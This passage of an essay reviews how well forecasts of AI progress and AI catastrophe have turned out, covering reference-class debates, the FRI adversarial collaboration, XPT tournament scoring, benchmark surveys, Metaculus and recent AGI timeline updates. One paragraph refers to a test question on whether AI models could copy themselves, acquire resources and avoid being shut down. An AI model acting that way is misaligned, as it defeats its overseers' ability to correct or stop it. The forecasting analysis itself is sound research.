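Yudkowsky accepted base rates when there are many past cases and the new one is about as similar to them as they are to one another. For example, students who expect to finish an essay ten days early, but have always finished one day early, will probably finish one day early again. Self-improving AI differs from farming far more than one essay differs from the next, so the outside view's success with essays is little evidence that it will work for AI. He also objected that calling one estimate "the outside view" implied that further arguments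 were excuses and that the discussion should stop.

Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair, because he had discussed the subject at length and not merely projected a growth rate. He also saw the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. Every forecast relies on general concepts, and "intelligence" and "self-improving" are two of them, so he wanted to know how well they had worked for people who used them in the past. This is a fair challenge, because causal reasoning about AI has no long record of success either, but it doesn't show that growth rates are the better guide.

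Kokotajlo, who had earlier encouraged wider use of the outside view, came to think that people should stop using the term. In discussions of AI, people were applying it to reference classes, trend extrapolation, expert surveys, averages of several methods, and a general distrust of claims that sound like science fiction. Some called a model of AI timelines an outside view, while others called the same model an inside view. Kokotajlo still favored reference classes, but objected that their good reputation was giving other methods undeserved credibility. None of the studies described earlier suggests that distrusting strange-sounding claims makes forecasts better.

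### The case of catastrophe

The choice of reference class matters most for the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Skeptics point out that new technologies have hardly ever caused disasters close to that scale, but the probability this implies depends on how many past inventions are comparable to AI. If 1,000 are comparable and none wiped out humanity, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 1,002 chance of doing so, or about 0.1%. If only 20 are comparable, the chance is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. The count of past human extinctions also has to be zero, because otherwise nobody would be alive to count them.

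Some critics of the skeptics accept their reference class but argue that specific reasons for concern, such as the difficulty of controlling a system more capable than its makers, outweigh its base rate. Others say that AI belongs in a different class, the arrival of a more intelligent species, and point out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. That class also has problems, because its main evidence is a single species counted once per continent, and the mammals, unlike people building AI, had no part in designing the more intelligent species.

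In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues examined how far such differences divide informed people. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI experts concerned about the risk and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

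The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to the risk. The gap's persistence is more informative than its initial size, because the organizers had chosen people who disagreed and both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well.

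According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the record of intelligent species displacing others. Raising the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 25% would take evidence 333 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The skeptics doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps could justify so large a change.

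The skeptics were more open to demonstrations. One question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 1%, about ten times the original figure, but the median skeptic gave that answer only a 1% chance. The concerned group put the chance of a "yes" at 25%, and a "no" would lower their median estimate of the risk from 25% to about 23%. For a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts.

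Different starting points don't explain all of the disagreement between the groups. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would do severe harm of some kind within a thousand years. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median years of 2450 for the skeptics and 2045 for the concerned group. Assuming that the world changes slowly would produce this difference, but so would different views about how AI works, and the study did not separate these explanations.

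Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, argued about which side had the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while the skeptics could point to the historical record. Another replied that this did not make long arguments any more reliable, and that the arguments' failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counted against them. This last point has some merit, although people who forecast elections and wars well may not forecast AI well.

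### Using more than one class

Defenders of base rates can accept much of this criticism and still keep the method. Davidson advises listing several reference classes, working out what each implies, and weighting them by relevance. Forecasters can then state their reasons for departing from the result, so that others can challenge each one.

The same approach shows where forecasters disagree about catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the class of new technologies implies a 0.1% risk and the class of more intelligent species implies 50%. Giving the second class a weight of 10% produces an overall risk of 5.1%, while a weight of 1% produces 0.6%. The result depends almost entirely on the weight given to the second class. No frequency can supply that weight, but the two sides would at least know to argue about it.

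A single percentage can also hide how little evidence supports it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness, and that other mathematical tools may suit it better. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Similarly, a forecaster with no basis for weighting the two reference classes could report a range from 0.1% to 50%. Reporting that range would be more candid than reporting 5.1%, but of little use to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

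## How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Researchers can now check forecasts about AI from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts spend four months forecasting threats to humanity, debating their forecasts in teams and revising them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, which the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts.

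AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. Both groups forecast how well AI would score on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). They also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

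| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unlikely things happen, so a low probability isn't in itself a mistake. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four, based on the superforecasters' probabilities, would have been about 3 in 100,000. But better language models raised all the scores together, so the four misses are probably closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. Even if the outcomes were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four could be no higher than 2.3%, the lowest of the separate probabilities.

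Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on all six questions, so they were less accurate about AI but more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

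Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two rules that require almost no judgment, predicting no change and extrapolating the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on these. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

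The no-change rule's success over the whole set is weak evidence that it would work for AI, because a forecast of no change does badly on a benchmark whose scores are rising fast.

### Did base rates cause the misses?

Trend extrapolation is an outside view that can predict very fast progress, so taking an outside view does not by itself explain the superforecasters' errors. Good Judgment Project training taught people to ask how often something happens, and sudden leaps are rare, which may be why the superforecasters gave AI's leaps the lowest probabilities. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a forecasting model whose default inputs Epoch AI had extrapolated from historical trends. The model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's staff did not adopt this as their overall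 view, but it is far earlier than the tournament superforecasters' median of 2060 for "advanced AI", which they seemed to regard as easier to achieve.

On the carbon-capture question, superforecasters expected too much change, forecasting 32 times as much capture as there was. This also counts against the idea that they always stay too close to the present.

Forecasts for the MATH benchmark show how much depends on which history a forecaster uses. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored forecasts he had commissioned two years earlier, along with several others. The commissioned forecasters had expected the best MATH score to be about 13% by mid-2022. It was 50%, because a new model, Minerva, had just raised the record from 7%. In the tournament's first round, at around the same time, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the record would be above 55% in 2024.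 A trend that included Minerva would have supported a much higher forecast than one that ended just before it. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time.

The superforecasters later raised their MATH forecasts, but not by enough. At least one participant cited the earlier misses as a reason not to underestimate progress again. This is also base-rate reasoning, with past forecasts of AI benchmarks as the reference class, and it supported forecasting faster progress.

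*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects the tournament teams' summaries of their arguments about when advanced AI would arrive. One team attributed its main disagreement to which period members relied on. Some projected forward from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others looked at about 75 years in which optimistic predictions about AI had repeatedly failed. Both sides were taking an outside view and were in effect disagreeing about the reference class. The same team cited Davidson's 8% estimate for 2036.

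Other arguments for late dates came from the inside view. Some forecasters thought that larger models would stop bringing large gains, or that a system good at separate tasks would struggle to combine them. One team suggested that humanity might live in a simulation whose controllers would block the technology. Doubts about how AI works could therefore have produced the same low forecasts without base rates.

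These summaries can't settle the question because they are about the arrival of advanced AI, not the four scored outcomes, and each covers a whole team, so nobody can match an argument to an individual's accuracy. The data don't show whether the superforecasters relied on too long a history, adjusted too little for recent progress, or knew too little about the field.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

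A later survey shows more clearly how people forecast benchmarks. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict AI scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed the results. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 scores, which the organizers added several weeks after the survey opened.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
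| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was closer to the result than a no-change forecast would have been on all five benchmarks. On a question about public opinion, a no-change forecast would have been closer. The share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem rose from about 0.45% to 0.625%, while the median forecast was 2%.

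A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents had focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating from past benchmark scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill. More attention to the trend would probably have improved the Cybench forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, however, some respondents reasoned that benchmark scores usually approach their ceiling quickly once they start to climb. That is a sensible use of a reference class, but it led to forecasts that were too high.

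Forecasts based on a trend can still be wrong, as the revenue forecasts were. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple. They also started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

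The respondents were atypical forecasters who came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This may help explain why they did better on benchmarks than the tournament's participants had, although respondents who expected such machines later were about as accurate as the rest.

*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a March 2025 article, Todd had published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and these were also too low. Todd also argued in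 that article that the main drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and then rapidly becoming superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older survey in which 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

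### Metaculus

Metaculus, the forecasting site, has a good record on AI benchmarks, but there is little scored evidence. Steinhardt compared forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores by June 2023. He ranked the Metaculus crowd's forecasts first, slightly ahead of his own, followed by those of the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and the forecasters on another platform, Hypermind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also reports that Metaculus and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, but it relies on the same experiment.

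That ranking is based on two outcomes. The tournament had asked for scores in 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so Steinhardt judged its participants against Metaculus's updated forecast for 2024. This was reasonable at the time, but it favors Metaculus because it uses the site's own forecast in place of the actual results. The tournament's later scoring supports his view that the experts did better than the superforecasters on these benchmarks, but does not test Metaculus.

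Steinhardt combined the two views in his own forecasts. He looked at overall trends and listed specific ways models might improve, with a rough gain for each. For MATH, he thought the listed improvements could easily add 14 percentage points in a year, and the score rose by 18. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither was far from what he expected.

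Metaculus also hosts questions about when general AI will arrive, and its forecast dates moved much closer in 2022. A tournament team noted that the median for an easier version of the milestone had moved six years closer that year. The median for a harder version had moved 15 years closer within months, to 2042. Hadshar reports that by the end of October the medians were 2028 for the easier version and 2040 for the harder one. The tournament's definition of advanced AI was between the two in difficulty, but the superforecasters' median was 20 years later than Metaculus's date for the harder version.

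A change in a forecast date doesn't show whether the forecast is accurate. Large revisions are appropriate after surprising news. But if forecasters use everything they know, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that they are updating too slowly.

### Where forecasters stand now

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as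 much to run as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters gave the same probability and a conditional date of 2047, so they are no longer the more cautious group on this question. Without the assumption that AGI arrives this century, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and even odds only sometime between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

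Those dates summarize many separate judgments rather than a single trend, and the judgments vary widely. In an earlier analysis of the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement among experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress and relies on explicit extrapolation. Its original model used the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. The forecasters prefer the speed-up measure, and they estimate how long the speed-up, minus one, takes to double. For example, if programmers now work 1.5 times as fast, one doubling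 raises that to 2 times and another to 3. The forecasters continue the trend until it reaches the level that, in their judgment, corresponds to an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without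 AI.

Their simpler methods extrapolate the recent pace of progress, the speed-up that staff report, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. The resulting dates run from 2027 to mid-2028. The trends are short, and much of the evidence comes from one company. The forecasts also depend on the trends continuing up to a point that no company has yet reached.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An AI could replace the researchers inside one company without being on sale or able to do a lawyer's job. But the two groups also disagree about the pace of progress. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's milestone requires less skill, although it also sets a cost limit and requires a commercial product, and the panel's experts gave it only about a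 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered before METR published its estimate, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The panel's short-term forecasts already look too slow. Its experts predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by December had already happened. A jump on one software test is weak evidence about every non-physical occupation, so their date of 2050 isn't necessarily wrong by a similar proportion. The 2022 tournament's question about general AI will resolve sooner, because it is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will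 affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the AI experts gave it 9%.
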